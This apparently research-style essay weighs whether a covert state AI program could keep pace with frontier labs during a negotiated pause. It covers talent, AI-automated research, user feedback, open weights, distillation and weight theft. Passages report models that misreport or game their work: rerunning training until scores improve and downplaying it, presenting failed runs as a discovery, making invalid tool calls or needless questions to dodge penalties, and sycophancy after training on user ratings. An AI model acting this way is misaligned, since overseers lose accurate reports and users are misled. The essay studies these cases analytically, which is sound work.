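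A program with fewer chips needs fewer people to direct them. If 500 researchers shared the 500,000 H100e in the scenario's branch, each would have 1,000. Tülu 3 had between 5 and 30 chips per author. An open lab with a fifth of the world's research chips in the scenario would have 20 million H100e, or 4,000 for each of 5,000 technical staff. With these staff numbers, which are made up but plausible, the covert program would be shorter of chips than of people, and its talent would fall short mainly in quality.

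### Meta's bought team and DeepSeek's home-grown one

Meta's recent hiring suggests how fast a well-funded company can build a team when it doesn't have to hide anything. After its Llama 4 model disappointed in 2025, Meta rebuilt its AI organisation. It invested $14.3 billion in the data company Scale AI, which Kan and colleagues think it did mainly to hire Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, and his best staff. It spent over $1 billion more to buy out the venture fund of two other recruits, Nat Friedman and Daniel Gross. By the end of June 2025 it had reportedly hired at least 14 researchers from its rivals.

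The new team's first model, Muse Spark, came out in April 2026, about ten months later. It trailed two Chinese open-weight models of about the same date, DeepSeek v4 Pro and Kimi K2.6, on most tests. Meta's engineers tried its successor, Muse Spark 1.1, before its release and found it roughly as good as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at general work. Kan and colleagues wrote in July that even if all went well, Meta wouldn't catch up with OpenAI and Anthropic until the end of 2026.

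Kan and colleagues attribute the slow start to having to rebuild a team from nothing, and think its rate of improvement matters more. That is a fair reading, but famous researchers with huge resources still needed most of a year to produce a model that was behind free alternatives. They probably owed some of their earlier effectiveness to the tools and colleagues they left behind. Culture also got in the way. Meta hired three people from OpenAI's computing team in April, and one had quit by July over problems in Meta's infrastructure organisation. One company's experience can't give a reliable figure for the delay, but it suggests that a covert program should allow about a year for a new team to become productive, and longer if its members have never trained a frontier model.

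DeepSeek is better evidence that a state could manage with its own people. CSIS, a Washington think tank, reports that DeepSeek's technical team seems to have been educated and trained almost entirely in China. By January 2025 the company had models broadly comparable to the best American ones of mid-2024. A covert Chinese program would therefore not depend on foreigners or on graduates of foreign universities.

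But DeepSeek took longer to build than its founding date of 2023 suggests. Its parent company, High-Flyer, is a hedge fund that used AI to trade. Liang Wenfeng, who co-founded High-Flyer in 2015 and now also runs DeepSeek, has said that the fund had 100 AI chips in 2015 and 1,000 in 2019. By mid-2022 it had more than 10,000 of Nvidia's A100s, then the best available, and had spent about $180 million on two data centres. Only four other companies in China owned as many A100s. Fast trading also taught its engineers to make their machines run as fast as possible, and this skill is so useful in AI that American labs recruit from trading firms as well. DeepSeek therefore started with several years of tacit knowledge that its staff had gained in a legal and very profitable business.

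A state could save those years by taking over an entire working team, which would preserve the team's tacit knowledge. This is probably the best option for a government that wants results quickly, but it would also be the easiest to notice. DeepSeek's founder, Liang, attended a high-profile gathering of technology executives with Xi Jinping in February 2025, and DeepSeek's app was for a time the most downloaded free app in Apple's American store. Rivals would want to know why such a prominent company had stopped releasing models.

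### AI in place of researchers

All of this matters less if AI can do the research, which would also leave fewer people who could inform on the program. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) is the best measurement of this ability so far. It tests how well AI designs experiments and draws the right conclusions from them, which is one part of what researchers call taste.

The test has eight research tasks, such as choosing training data or fine-tuning a model. The AI under test acts as the researcher and describes each experiment in words. A second AI, the same one in every run, writes the code, runs the experiment on a single H100 and reports the results. Each attempt ends after 40 hours of chip time or 120 hours in total. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 human experts, some of whom had recently worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Nvidia. At least two experts attempted each task under the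 same limits, without AI help in designing experiments, and the AI's result is compared with the best human attempt.

The score measures how efficiently the researcher uses chips. Let $s$ be the lower of the two final results, and let $H(s)$ be the chip hours a run needs to reach it, with the weaker run charged for its whole budget. The AI's multiplier is then

$$m = \frac{H_{\text{expert}}(s)}{H_{\text{AI}}(s)}$$

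If the AI matches the expert's final result after 20 of the 40 hours, $m$ is 2. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 2.3 across tasks, with a 95 percent range of 1.15 to 4.37. An attempt cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for a human expert. The best models' multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025, after doubling every 14 months before that.

For a covert program, a multiplier of 2.3 would be like having 2.3 times as many chips for experiments, at least where experiments have to run one after another. That would more than make up for a lack of expert experimenters, if the result carried over to large-scale research. It may not carry over in full, because the tasks are small and have a quick, reliable score. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four tasks, the multiplier of an earlier model, Opus 5.0, fell from 1.12 to 0.54, though with so few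 tasks the drop could be due to chance. Another model, Fable 5.1, rarely repeated an experiment to check whether a gain was just luck, whereas the strongest human experts checked for this from the start.

Jaffe and Sherburn had an AI classify 540 of the models' submissions, and it found none with a component that was new to the literature. The human experts' submissions had none either, so the lack of novelty may be due more to the 40-hour tasks than to the limits of AI.

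*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a more direct test of invention, in which Epoch AI gave two models 3,000 hours of chip time each to devise a new post-training method. Their results were compared with those of a method that human researchers had recently published and the models had never seen. After an adjustment for slower training, the better model achieved at most 15 percent of the human method's gains. Both models also repeated nearly identical training runs until one scored better by chance, then downplayed this or left it out of their reports. Newer models that had probably seen the human method's paper in training still fell short of its results. This suggests that a written description isn't enough for an AI either.

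In November, Epoch AI published a broader test based on its own staff's work, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026). None of the six models tested met the standard for an employee. In research tasks, they tended to reuse existing ideas, settle for their first attempt and miss the key findings. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that in the previous round, GPT-6 Astra set a limit too low in a pilot experiment, so 22 percent of the runs couldn't return an answer. It then presented these failures as an important discovery about the models it was testing.

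These results conflict less than they seem to, because current models are very good at improving a measurable score when the problem is already set, but much weaker at finding a new approach or judging their own work. In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu, Ning and colleagues (2026) compared over 90,000 AI research proposals with papers that scientists later published. They similarly found that the models matched the scientists' broad directions but fell far behind on concrete approaches. A covert program that mostly follows published work could use the models' strengths, but it would still need experienced people to catch their mistakes and would struggle to hire them.

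Automated researchers also use chips. TasteVal's 40-hour limit covers chip time for the experiments but not for the AI's own thinking. At the $2.50 an hour that Jaffe and Sherburn assume, 40 hours of chip time cost $100, which leaves about $180 of the $282 for running the AI systems. The true extra cost is smaller, because the human experts used the AI coder too and the prices include the developers' profit. The extra cost would also matter less in experiments that use thousands of chips. But a frontier lab has the chips to let each automated researcher think for longer.

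Whether a covert program would have a model as good as Opus 5.5 depends on the date. It couldn't safely use Opus 5.5 itself, because Anthropic runs the model on servers it controls and could see the requests. It would need a copy on its own chips, either an open-weight model or one from a domestic lab. By 2029, when the scenario's deal begins, a state with a strong AI industry will very probably have something better than Opus 5.5. The frontier labs will have moved on too, and the gap between the two sides' models is what affects the race. If the multiplier doubles every $d$ months, a program whose models are $L$ months behind gets less from each experiment by a factor of

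$$2^{L/d}$$

A six-month lag in models would cut the program's efficiency to a quarter of the labs' at TasteVal's recent doubling time of three months, or to about three quarters at the older figure of 14 months. Automation would therefore make any lag in models more harmful to the program.

A pause in the open projects would shrink that lag. AI might also improve its own taste fast enough for progress to keep accelerating on a fixed stock of chips. When Jaffe and Sherburn put their trend into the AI Futures Project's forecasting model, the probability of such a feedback loop rose from 51 to 88 percent. They call this a naive extrapolation because it assumes that taste improves as fast in frontier research as in tasks on a single chip. If the loop is possible, the frontier labs would probably reach it first, but a covert program with few researchers could eventually reach it too.

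## What labs learn from deployment and a covert program cannot

Frontier labs also learn from their users, who give a model far more varied work than its makers would think of. A covert program would have at most a few thousand users, all under orders to keep quiet. Nobody has published a test of two otherwise identical models, one trained with the help of public users and one without, so it is unknown how much worse the program's models would be. The closest evidence, from companies that sell coding assistants, suggests that learning from users makes a model more convenient to use but adds less to what it can do.

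### How use improves a model

Users show a lab where its model fails. *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (Gong, Liggett, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes how Microsoft developed the model that suggests a programmer's next edit in its coding assistant. The team A/B tested 24 versions, giving each to some randomly chosen users while others kept the old one. It stopped four of the tests early, mostly because the new version was clearly doing worse. For the other 20, it compared users' behaviour with the versions' scores on five offline tests, which need no users. None of the reported correlations was statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons. The analysis covered only about ten versions in each of two phases, so it could easily have missed a real link, but it gives little reason to trust offline scores alone. Users tended to dismiss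 more suggestions from versions that scored higher on one of the offline tests, perhaps because those versions made more suggestions.

Users' reactions can also train a model directly. A lab can collect thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, or record whether a programmer keeps an edit or deletes it. Even an ordinary complaint is useful, and Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, worked out how to learn from one without anybody labelling the conversation. Let $x$ be the conversation so far, $y_i$ the $i$-th fragment of the model's answer, $y_{<i}$ the part of the answer before it, and $o$ the user's next message. The score of each fragment is

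$$A_i = \log \frac{\pi(y_i \mid x, o, y_{<i})}{\pi(y_i \mid x, y_{<i})}$$

where $\pi$ is the probability that the model gives to the fragment. The top line lets the model see the user's reply in advance, and the bottom line doesn't. If the fragment becomes less likely once the model has seen the reply, the score is negative and training discourages it. Suppose someone asks for a yes or no, gets a whole sentence and complains. The surplus words then get negative scores.

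Kleine Buening and colleagues trained four small models on 14,000 public conversations. One, Qwen3-8B, improved from 49.3 to 51.9 percent on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of how often a judge prefers a model's answers to a reference model's. A smaller version gained 8.2 points on the same test but got slightly worse at hard maths and coding questions.

Other researchers have had less success. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, found that the content of users' feedback improved a model on short questions but not on longer, more complex ones. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, defend the value of feedback. They took 1,000 answers that real users had complained about and asked two models to revise them, with and without the complaint. Seeing the complaint raised the share of problems fixed from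 70 to 89 percent for the larger model and from 26 to 53 percent for the smaller one. An AI grader decided what counted as fixed, and it agreed only weakly with a human checker on these conversations, so the exact figures are unreliable. But the pattern was the same for 2,000 answers with planted errors, where the grader and the human mostly agreed. The experiment shows that complaints help a model repair an answer, but not how much better a model becomes after training on them.

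Some users try to misuse the model, and their tricks expose flaws that the lab can fix. Labs also pay specialists to attack their models before release, but there are far more users, and together they have more time. Strangers would pose little threat to a covert program because they couldn't reach its model, but without them the program would miss flaws that a foreign military might later exploit, for instance by planting instructions in a document that the AI reads.

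Finally, engineers who serve millions of people learn to run models efficiently. GitHub's *The road to better completions* reports that a new Copilot model handled three times as many requests at once with 35 percent less delay. Some of the tricks are simple. Copilot has to tell its model where the programmer's cursor is, and the cursor moves with nearly every keystroke. Gong and colleagues put this information at the end of the prompt so that the model could reuse its earlier work on everything above it. Such experience would help a covert program run more post-training attempts on each chip. But engineers publish many of these tricks, and the program would get plenty of practice from the attempts themselves.

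### Cursor's five-hour loop

The best-documented case of training on live users comes from Cursor, which makes an AI code editor. Cursor began with Tab, a small model that suggests the next edit as a programmer types. Tab handles over 400 million requests a day, and Cursor trains it on which suggestions programmers accept or reject.

A simple version of such a reward shows what a model can learn this way. Suppose an accepted suggestion earns $a$ points, a rejected one costs $b$, and silence earns nothing. A suggestion with a probability $p$ of acceptance then pays off on average only if

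$$p > \frac{b}{a+b}$$

If an accepted suggestion earns three points and a rejected one loses one point, the model should make a suggestion only when it has at least a 25 percent chance of being accepted. In September 2025, Cursor announced that its newly trained Tab model made 21 percent fewer suggestions and had a 28 percent higher acceptance rate. If both figures are relative changes, multiplying 0.79 by 1.28 gives 1.01, so programmers accepted almost exactly as many suggestions as before. Most of the improvement came from leaving out bad suggestions, which makes the product much less annoying but doesn't mean the model can write harder code.

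Cursor then applied the method to Composer, a larger model that can carry out whole programming tasks. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes the steps. (RL is reinforcement learning, in which a model tries things and training favours whatever earned a high reward.) The editor on each user's computer records how the user responds to Composer's work, including what happens to its edits. Cursor gathers billions of tokens, or fragments of text, from these sessions and converts the responses into rewards. It then adjusts all of Composer's parameters, tests the new version to check that nothing important has got worse, and releases it to users. The full cycle takes about five hours.

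Speed matters because the data should come from the same version of the model that is being trained. Jackson and colleagues expect training on data from an older version to be harder and more likely to push a behaviour past the point where it helps. Even with fresh data, the signal is so noisy that each update needs a very large batch.

In A/B tests on Composer 1.5, programmers kept 2.28 percent more of its edits and sent 3.13 percent fewer dissatisfied follow-ups. Its responses came 10.3 percent faster. Jackson and colleagues don't report how many updates these gains took. The gains are useful to a company with strong competitors, but small next to the differences between generations of models. They also don't include what Cursor's engineers had already learned from users about what programmers ask for.

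A covert program could probably collect enough text for a similar loop. If 500 researchers each used a coding agent that processed 10 million tokens a day, which is a made-up but plausible figure, they would produce 5 billion tokens daily. They would find it harder to tell whether an update had worked. Let $p$ be the share of requests that lead to a dissatisfied follow-up, and $r$ the relative change that the program wants to detect. For an 80 percent chance of detecting it at the usual 5 percent significance level, each of the two groups in an A/B test needs roughly

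$$n \approx \frac{16\,(1-p)}{p\,r^2}$$

requests. If 10 percent of requests end in dissatisfaction, a change as small as Composer's 3.13 percent takes about 150,000 requests per group. Five hundred people making 20 requests a day would need a month to supply them, and longer in practice, because requests from the same person tend to resemble each other. The program could still spot large improvements quickly, but it would be nearly blind to the small ones that companies add up.

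Live training also taught Composer to cheat. Cursor at first threw away any example in which the model made an invalid request to a tool, such as a command to read a file. Composer therefore learned to make invalid requests on tasks it was likely to fail, because a discarded example couldn't earn a bad reward. Later, it began asking needless questions to avoid risky edits, since it wasn't penalised for code it hadn't written. Cursor noticed that the model was making fewer and fewer edits, and changed the reward. Jackson and colleagues argue that real users make cheating easier to catch, whereas in a simulation a cheating model just gets a higher score. That is true of cheating that annoys people, but Cursor caught the second case by tracking how often the model made edits, which a covert program could do too.

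### When users teach the wrong thing

User feedback can also make a model worse. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged their anger and impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes that the new reward, together with other changes, weakened the main reward, which had limited flattery.

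An update to GPT‑4o did well in OpenAI's offline tests, and users in an A/B test seemed to like it, but some of the company's expert testers felt that something was slightly off. OpenAI trusted the users and began releasing the update on 24 April. By 27 April it was clear that the model was not behaving as intended, and OpenAI began to withdraw the update the next day. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback.

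The episode shows that a small expert staff can notice a problem that an A/B test misses. But the public exposed the full problem within days, and no one knows how long the experts would have needed to do so alone. GitHub had a milder version of the same problem. It had trained Copilot to maximise its acceptance rate, then realised that this could reward many short, simple suggestions. It therefore began to measure how much of the accepted code programmers kept.

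### Substitutes for the public

The most important substitute for users is the training environment, a simulated workplace with tasks that software can mark. Kourabi and Patel (2026), in *RL Environments and RL for Science*, count more than 35 companies that sell them. Some copy well-known websites, for about $20,000 each, so that an AI can practise ordering a meal or filling in a form. OpenAI has bought hundreds of these copies. At that price, 500 would cost $10 million, which is trivial for a state.

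Coding environments are cheaper still and can be built without any users, because programmers have published vast amounts of raw material. Kourabi and Patel describe a project that started with 450,000 proposed changes to public software and kept those that fixed a clearly described problem and came with tests. An AI worked out how to install each program. Software then kept only the tasks where at least one test failed before the fix and all the tests concerned passed after it, which left 21,336. DeepSeek used 24,667 coding tasks from the same kind of source to train its V3.2 model. Developers can make more by planting bugs in working programs.

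Even companies with many users depend on such tasks. Jackson and colleagues call simulated environments the primary way to train models like Cursor's Composer. When a later version, Composer 2.5, began solving most of its training problems, Cursor created synthetic ones to keep it improving.

The environments lack real users. Jackson and colleagues say that it is much easier to simulate a computer than the person using it, who may give vague instructions or change their mind halfway through. The simulated computer also has to be convincing. The Cursor researcher Federico Cassano says in Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks* that a model can sometimes detect that its environment is fake. It may then learn habits that it drops in real use. Commissioned tasks also contain only the difficulties that someone thought to include.

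An AI grader can partly replace users' judgement. GitHub built one for Copilot so that its model could learn from code that no person had labelled. But Don-Yehiya and colleagues found that a strong AI judge often failed to prefer a corrected answer when it couldn't see the user's complaint. They selected cases in which a model had fixed the problem when it was given the complaint but not when it revised its answer without it, then showed the judge both revisions. On the real conversations, the judge preferred the corrected answer only 34 percent of the time when the larger model had written the revisions, and 54 percent when the smaller one had. In a further test, a model was worse at judging answers to problems it couldn't fix by itself. A program that relied on AI graders would therefore tend to miss the same mistakes its models miss.

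The covert program's own staff could fill some of these gaps. Microsoft's developers found that Copilot often put new code a line or two away from where it belonged, which neither the offline tests nor the A/B tests had revealed. They turned the worst failures into a test of 19 cases and used it to screen later versions. Staff are worse at noticing small differences. When Microsoft surveyed about 200 of its most active internal users about a new version, 25 replied and 22 of them had noticed no change. In public A/B tests, the final version showed its suggestions about 11 percent faster, with a very small margin of error. A secret program could get more replies by making the survey compulsory, but this wouldn't help staff notice such small changes.

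The bigger problem with staff is their lack of variety. A few hundred AI researchers would test the model thoroughly on AI research but hardly at all on medicine, farming or the law. Government agencies would add some variety, since a state employs doctors and accountants as well as soldiers, but their work would still be narrower than the public's. Telling 5,000 more people about the program would also create a more than 99 percent chance of exposure in the first year, at the earlier illustrative rate of one exposure per thousand people a year. Officials who didn't know where the model came from could reveal less, but they might wonder why it was so good.

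A state could also study conversations with other models, including public collections like the one Kleine Buening and colleagues used. These are plentiful and varied, though the answers in that collection came from GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4. The state would learn what people want from an AI and how older models disappointed them, but much less about where its own model goes wrong.

### Whether a powerful model needs customers

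*Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions*, an essay about AI companies that hide rapid progress, raises the objection that powerful models might need customer interactions for their training, which would force a company to keep offering its latest model to many people. The essay calls this and several other objections to its scenario reasonable but not damning. It doesn't answer this one in detail, but it expects companies to use their best models mainly for AI research and to care less about selling them.

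Kourabi and Patel partly support the objection. They think good user data allowed Cursor and a rival, Windsurf, to train competitive models without a big lab's resources. But their account of Google points the other way. By January 2026, Google's Gemini models had reached the frontier without being trained on how hundreds of millions of people use the company's documents, maps and spreadsheets. Google can see that behaviour, but Kourabi and Patel still expected it to take time and some office politics before the company trained Gemini on it.

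Chinese labs offer a rougher comparison. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) notes that labs with much less compute find it harder to serve many users, yet they have stayed fairly close to the leaders. But they still have some users and can learn from stronger models, so their success doesn't prove that a lab could manage without users. Epoch AI also thinks they still need their own training environments and reinforcement learning. A covert program could develop both in secret more easily than it could attract users.

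How much a covert program loses without public deployment probably depends on what its AI is for. If the goal is to automate AI research, the program's own researchers are the users it needs, and many results can be scored. An AI meant to run a ministry or persuade foreign voters would have to deal with people unlike the program's staff, and the program would have few chances to find out how it fails.

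Longer tasks may reduce the frontier labs' advantage. Jackson and colleagues expect that agents will soon work for hours before anyone checks on them, so feedback will come less often, but each judgement will be more informative because the user will be assessing finished work. That would suit a program with a few attentive users. Continual learning on the job would favour frontier labs, because they could combine what millions of copies learn in places such as hospitals and factories, including things that no training environment contains. A covert program's copies would learn a great deal about AI research but little about anything else.

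## Research already paid for, and how much of it can be borrowed

A frontier lab starts each new model with training code that works at large scale, libraries of data and practice tasks, and a record of which ideas failed, all of which it paid for while making earlier models. A covert program would start with much less. It could repeat the research on its own few chips, or it could use other people's results by reading published methods, downloading open-weight models, training on the outputs of stronger models, or stealing them.

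### How labs spread the cost of research

Labs amortise research by spreading its cost over everything it helps to produce. If an experiment reveals a better way to filter training data, the lab pays for the experiment once and uses the result in every later model. Customers' payments then cover the cost of the research, including the failures.

Epoch AI reports that AI labs use more of their compute for experiments than for anything else, including the final training runs that produce the models they release. Even MiniMax and Zhipu AI, two Chinese companies that mostly follow other labs and have far less compute than the leaders, use much more compute for experiments than for final runs.

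Anthropic published its results for the first nine months of 2026 as it prepared to sell shares to the public. According to MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026), it had revenue of $33.2 billion and expenses of $34.5 billion, more than half of which went on computing and infrastructure. Sacra's *Anthropic*, a profile for investors, puts computing and infrastructure at $18.8 billion. In the same months of 2025, Anthropic's revenue of $2.5 billion covered little more than half of its computing bill. A year later, revenue was almost 1.8 times the bill, so customers now pay for computing that investors used to fund. The company still made a small operating loss in the third quarter, on revenue of $17 billion, which it blamed mainly on the high price of compute bought under short-term commitments, according to Nolan's *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the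 third quarter* (2026).

The $18.8 billion covers both research and serving customers. If half of it went on research, that half would pay for about 570,000 H100s running day and night for nine months at $2.50 an hour each, the price that Jaffe and Sherburn assumed in their test of AI researchers. On these assumptions, one lab's research in 2026 used slightly more computing power than the 500,000 H100e of the covert program in Plan A's branch. The one-half share is a guess, and a big lab may pay less per hour, which would mean it used more chips.

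The covert program compares far worse by 2029, when it would need forty years to repeat one year of research by a lab with a fifth of the scenario's research chips. It could skip the failed experiments, but only if it knew which ones had failed.

A simple formula shows how much borrowing matters. Let $S$ be the chip time that a lab spends on research shared by $n$ models, and $f$ the chip time for each final run. The lab's cost per model is

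$$\frac{S}{n} + f$$

A program that trains one model, and borrows a share $b$ of the research it needs, pays

$$(1-b)\,S + f$$

Suppose the research takes 100 units of chip time and each final run takes 5. A lab that trains ten models uses an average of 15 units per model. A program that trains one model and borrows nothing uses 105, seven times as much. If it borrows three quarters of the research, it uses 30. To match the lab, it must borrow a share $b = 1 - 1/n$ of the research, where $n$ is the number of models the lab trains. Here that share is 90 percent.

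The example exaggerates the handicap somewhat. A covert program that survived for fifteen years would train several models and could reuse its own research for each. Research also goes out of date, so early experiments help a lab's tenth model less than they helped its second. But a state can't solve the problem with money alone, because its stock of hidden chips is fixed and every experiment it repeats uses chip time that could have gone to new work.

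### Published methods

Researchers can often copy a breakthrough quickly, even when its inventors explain little. Epoch AI gives the example of AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, which a small academic team nearly reproduced within seven months of its release. After OpenAI released o1, the first model trained to reason at length before it answers, several other labs followed within months. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek's version, R1, took 4 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations to train, compared with a speculative 4 × 10<sup>25</sup> for o1. Labs that follow benefit partly from knowing that something is possible, which helps them decide where to put their effort, and a covert program would learn this from any product announcement.

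Epoch AI still doubts that copying can make up for a tenfold gap in compute, roughly the gap it assumes between the leaders and their poorer rivals. In 2025, Anthropic alone spent over ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Zhipu AI together. Even a lab that understood a new method at once might need a three-month training run to use it, and the leaders would improve in the meantime. The leaders also read their rivals' papers, so copying helps both sides.

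Some of this applies less to a covert program. It would publish nothing, so the open labs couldn't copy its discoveries, and a three-month delay would matter little during Plan A's long pause. But its gap with a single lab in the scenario is forty to one, and it would miss much of what researchers tell each other informally. In *What It Takes to Compete in AI with the Latent Space Podcast*, Schneider and Hauser (2024) asked how unpublished methods get out of the leading labs. Shawn Wang, a Latent Space host, answered that it was "honestly, just San Francisco parties", where people who once studied or worked together meet and talk.

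Under Plan A, a covert program would rely less on gossip, because labs would publish nearly all their code and algorithms. *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, from the research organisation Forethought, warns that companies would have to publish new algorithms before regulators decided which ones were too dangerous to use. Anyone who broke the deal could then apply all the banned ones at once. Forethought is mainly worried about a cheat with enormous data centres, but a covert program could read the same publications.

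This could give the covert program better methods than the open projects use. Plan A proposes that those projects accept some inefficiency for safety, for instance by keeping a model's reasoning in words that people can read. A program that ignored this rule could get more capability from each chip. The open projects would have to outweigh that advantage with their much larger stock of chips, which is one more reason the plan lets compute grow.

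A shortage of compute might also make a covert program more inventive. Epoch AI notes that labs with little compute have good reason to look for risky ideas that save a lot of it, and DeepSeek has found several efficient methods. A lab with enormous training runs loses more when a risky idea fails, so it may prefer methods it knows will work. But Epoch AI thinks labs with more compute probably innovate faster, because they can test ideas at large scale. Google and OpenAI, which both have a lot of compute, developed modern language models and the first reasoning models.

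### Open-weight models

A program that downloads a model gets the result of someone else's training run, with years of research built into it. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how old that research is by finding when a publicly available closed model first matched each major open-weight model's score on an index of AI tests. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese lab Moonshot, was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November 2026. By 3 December it was still the best open-weight model, so the lag had grown to 93 days. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

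The lag looks longer on some other measures. Epoch AI finds that the best open-weight models have been four months behind on average since January 2026. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, puts the gap at six to seven months on hacking and other cybersecurity skills. *How far behind are open models?* compares scores on 17 tests and finds a gap of roughly four to six months on public tests but eight to ten months on private ones, whose questions developers can't see. The private figure probably better predicts how an open model would do on a covert program's own problems, because developers can tune a model to a public test without making it better at anything else.

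Raschka notes that labs may have reached the same scores earlier with unreleased models. A lab can use such models for research before it sells them. If AI does the research, even a three-month lag would halve what the program got from each experiment, given the recent doubling time that Jaffe and Sherburn measured.

The program would have enough chips to run such a model. Kimi K3, an earlier Moonshot model, has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to Sacra. At one byte each, the parameters would fill the memory of about 35 H100s. Half a million H100s could hold about 14,000 copies, or somewhat fewer because each copy also needs memory for the text it is processing. The program could also train the model further, as Cursor did when it built Composer 2.5 on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5.

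Making the next model would be harder. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) finds that none of the 16 notable open releases it examines includes the full recipe for its training data. A program with only the weights can improve the model it has, but it can't repeat the developer's process at a larger size. It would have to work out its own recipe or wait for the next release.

Plan A would publish research but keep the parameters of frontier models locked inside their data centres, so there might be no next release close to the frontier. A program that began in 2029 could still use the models already released, so it might start only a few months behind what the labs were selling. From then on, it would need another source of progress. Raschka's figure of 93 days is therefore useful for estimating how far behind the program would start, but is little help in estimating how far behind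 it would be in 2035.

### Distillation

Distillation could provide some of that progress. A developer asks a stronger model, the teacher, many questions and trains its own model on the answers. Epoch AI considers this the most promising way for labs with little compute to stay close to the leaders. The best evidence comes from DeepSeek's R1, which served as the teacher for several smaller models. The table gives the percentage of problems each model solved on AIME, a mathematics competition for American school students, on MATH, a larger set of competition problems, and on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. Active parameters are those a model uses for each fragment of text.

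| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 |
| Largest student | 32 billion | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 |
| Second student | 14 billion | 69.7 | 93.9 | 59.1 |
| Third student | 7 billion | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 |
| Smallest student | 1.5 billion | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 |

The students keep most of the teacher's skill at MATH even when they are very small, but lose much more on the other two tests. Epoch AI estimates that distillation cut the compute needed for a given score several-fold on GPQA, and by a factor of hundreds or more on MATH. It distrusts such a large difference between two tests, so it looks for broader evidence. Olmo 3, an open model, beat the best open models of its size on several tests after training on a sixth as much text. Distillation was only one part of its training, so it can't have saved more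 than a factor of six. People who compared GPT-5 with GPT-5-mini, a smaller model distilled from it, preferred the larger one only 56 percent of the time, though the smaller one is worse at recalling facts.

From this patchy evidence, Epoch AI weakly guesses that distillation can shrink a tenfold compute gap severalfold but not close it. If distillation cut the compute a covert program needed by two thirds, the forty-to-one gap with a single lab would shrink to about thirteen to one. The saving would apply only to abilities the teacher model already has, so a program can't overtake the frontier by copying its answers, although it could catch up during a pause and then try to go further with its own research.

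Distillation is cheap. About 4 billion tokens were enough to distil R1, and Epoch AI thinks MiniMax may have collected 100 billion from its interactions with Anthropic's Claude. Sacra lists the output of Claude Fable 5.1 at $50 per million tokens. At that price, 4 billion tokens would cost $200,000 and 100 billion would cost $5 million.

A covert program's main obstacle is that the best teacher models run on other people's servers. Labs look for customers who collect answers on a large scale, and Anthropic has publicly accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of doing so. An open company can survive such an accusation, but it could expose a secret program. Labs can also reserve their strongest models for customers they trust. The program could safely distil an open-weight model on its own chips, but that model would be months old at the start and years old later.

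Plan A wouldn't remove the temptation, because it lets the public keep using frontier models. Millions of people would have a legitimate reason to collect good answers from them, and some of those answers would end up in public collections.

### Theft

A thief could get what a lab neither publishes nor sells, including its newest model and its notes on failed experiments. The notes would save a program with few chips from repeating the failures.

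In the interview by Schneider and Hauser, Jordan Schneider asked whether a state that stole GPT-4's weights and read OpenAI's emails for a few months would have everything it needed. The guests thought it would not. Wang said that a thief would also need the code that runs the model, which it could only sometimes reconstruct from the weights. Experience of running a huge training job would be the hardest thing to steal, since much of it is specific to the data centre Microsoft built for OpenAI. His co-host Alessio Fanelli compared the problem to that of the Soviet chip industry, which could copy a product but not the process that made it, and so soon fell behind again.

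The guests' judgement of copying in general now looks wrong. They also said that no open model came close to the original GPT-4 and that the gap was widening. But by Raschka's measure, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was only 71 days behind the best closed models when it came out in July 2024, shortly before the interview appeared. Their point about process is more convincing, because it explains why a state with stolen weights might still struggle to train a successor.

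A pause would make theft more valuable. Fanelli noted that GPT-4 was already two years old, so anyone who stole it would start two years behind. If the leading projects paused at a certain level for five years, a model stolen in the first year would still be at the frontier in the fifth. He also thought a thief would lack the chips to serve many customers, but a secret state program would have no customers to serve.

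Plan A therefore treats the security of model weights as essential once AI is as capable as top human experts. It suggests limiting the data leaving a research data centre to about one megabyte a second and publishing a record of everything sent. At that rate, copying out a model the size of Kimi K3 would take about 32 days, even using the entire allowance. The models of the 2030s will probably be much larger and so take longer to copy, but the limit would do little to protect an algorithm that fits on a few pages.

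### How much Plan A would leak

One of Plan A's authors has estimated how much of the open projects' progress a covert program could use under three levels of openness. Under total research transparency, which the team recommends, labs publish almost all their code and algorithms but withhold weights and many datasets. Under filtered transparency, researchers work inside a secure area and auditors release edited reports, but the researchers sometimes go home and can share ideas they remember. Under algorithmic security, researchers and auditors stay on site and almost no information leaves. The last column gives the same author's estimate of how much safety-relevant information would reach the wider world.

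| Level of openness | Algorithms and data leaked | Weights leaked | Total progress usable by covert programs | Safety information available |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total research transparency | 67% | 10% | 38% | 90% |
| Filtered transparency | 47% | 1% | 24% | 40% |
| Algorithmic security | 14% | 0.1% | 7% | 0% |

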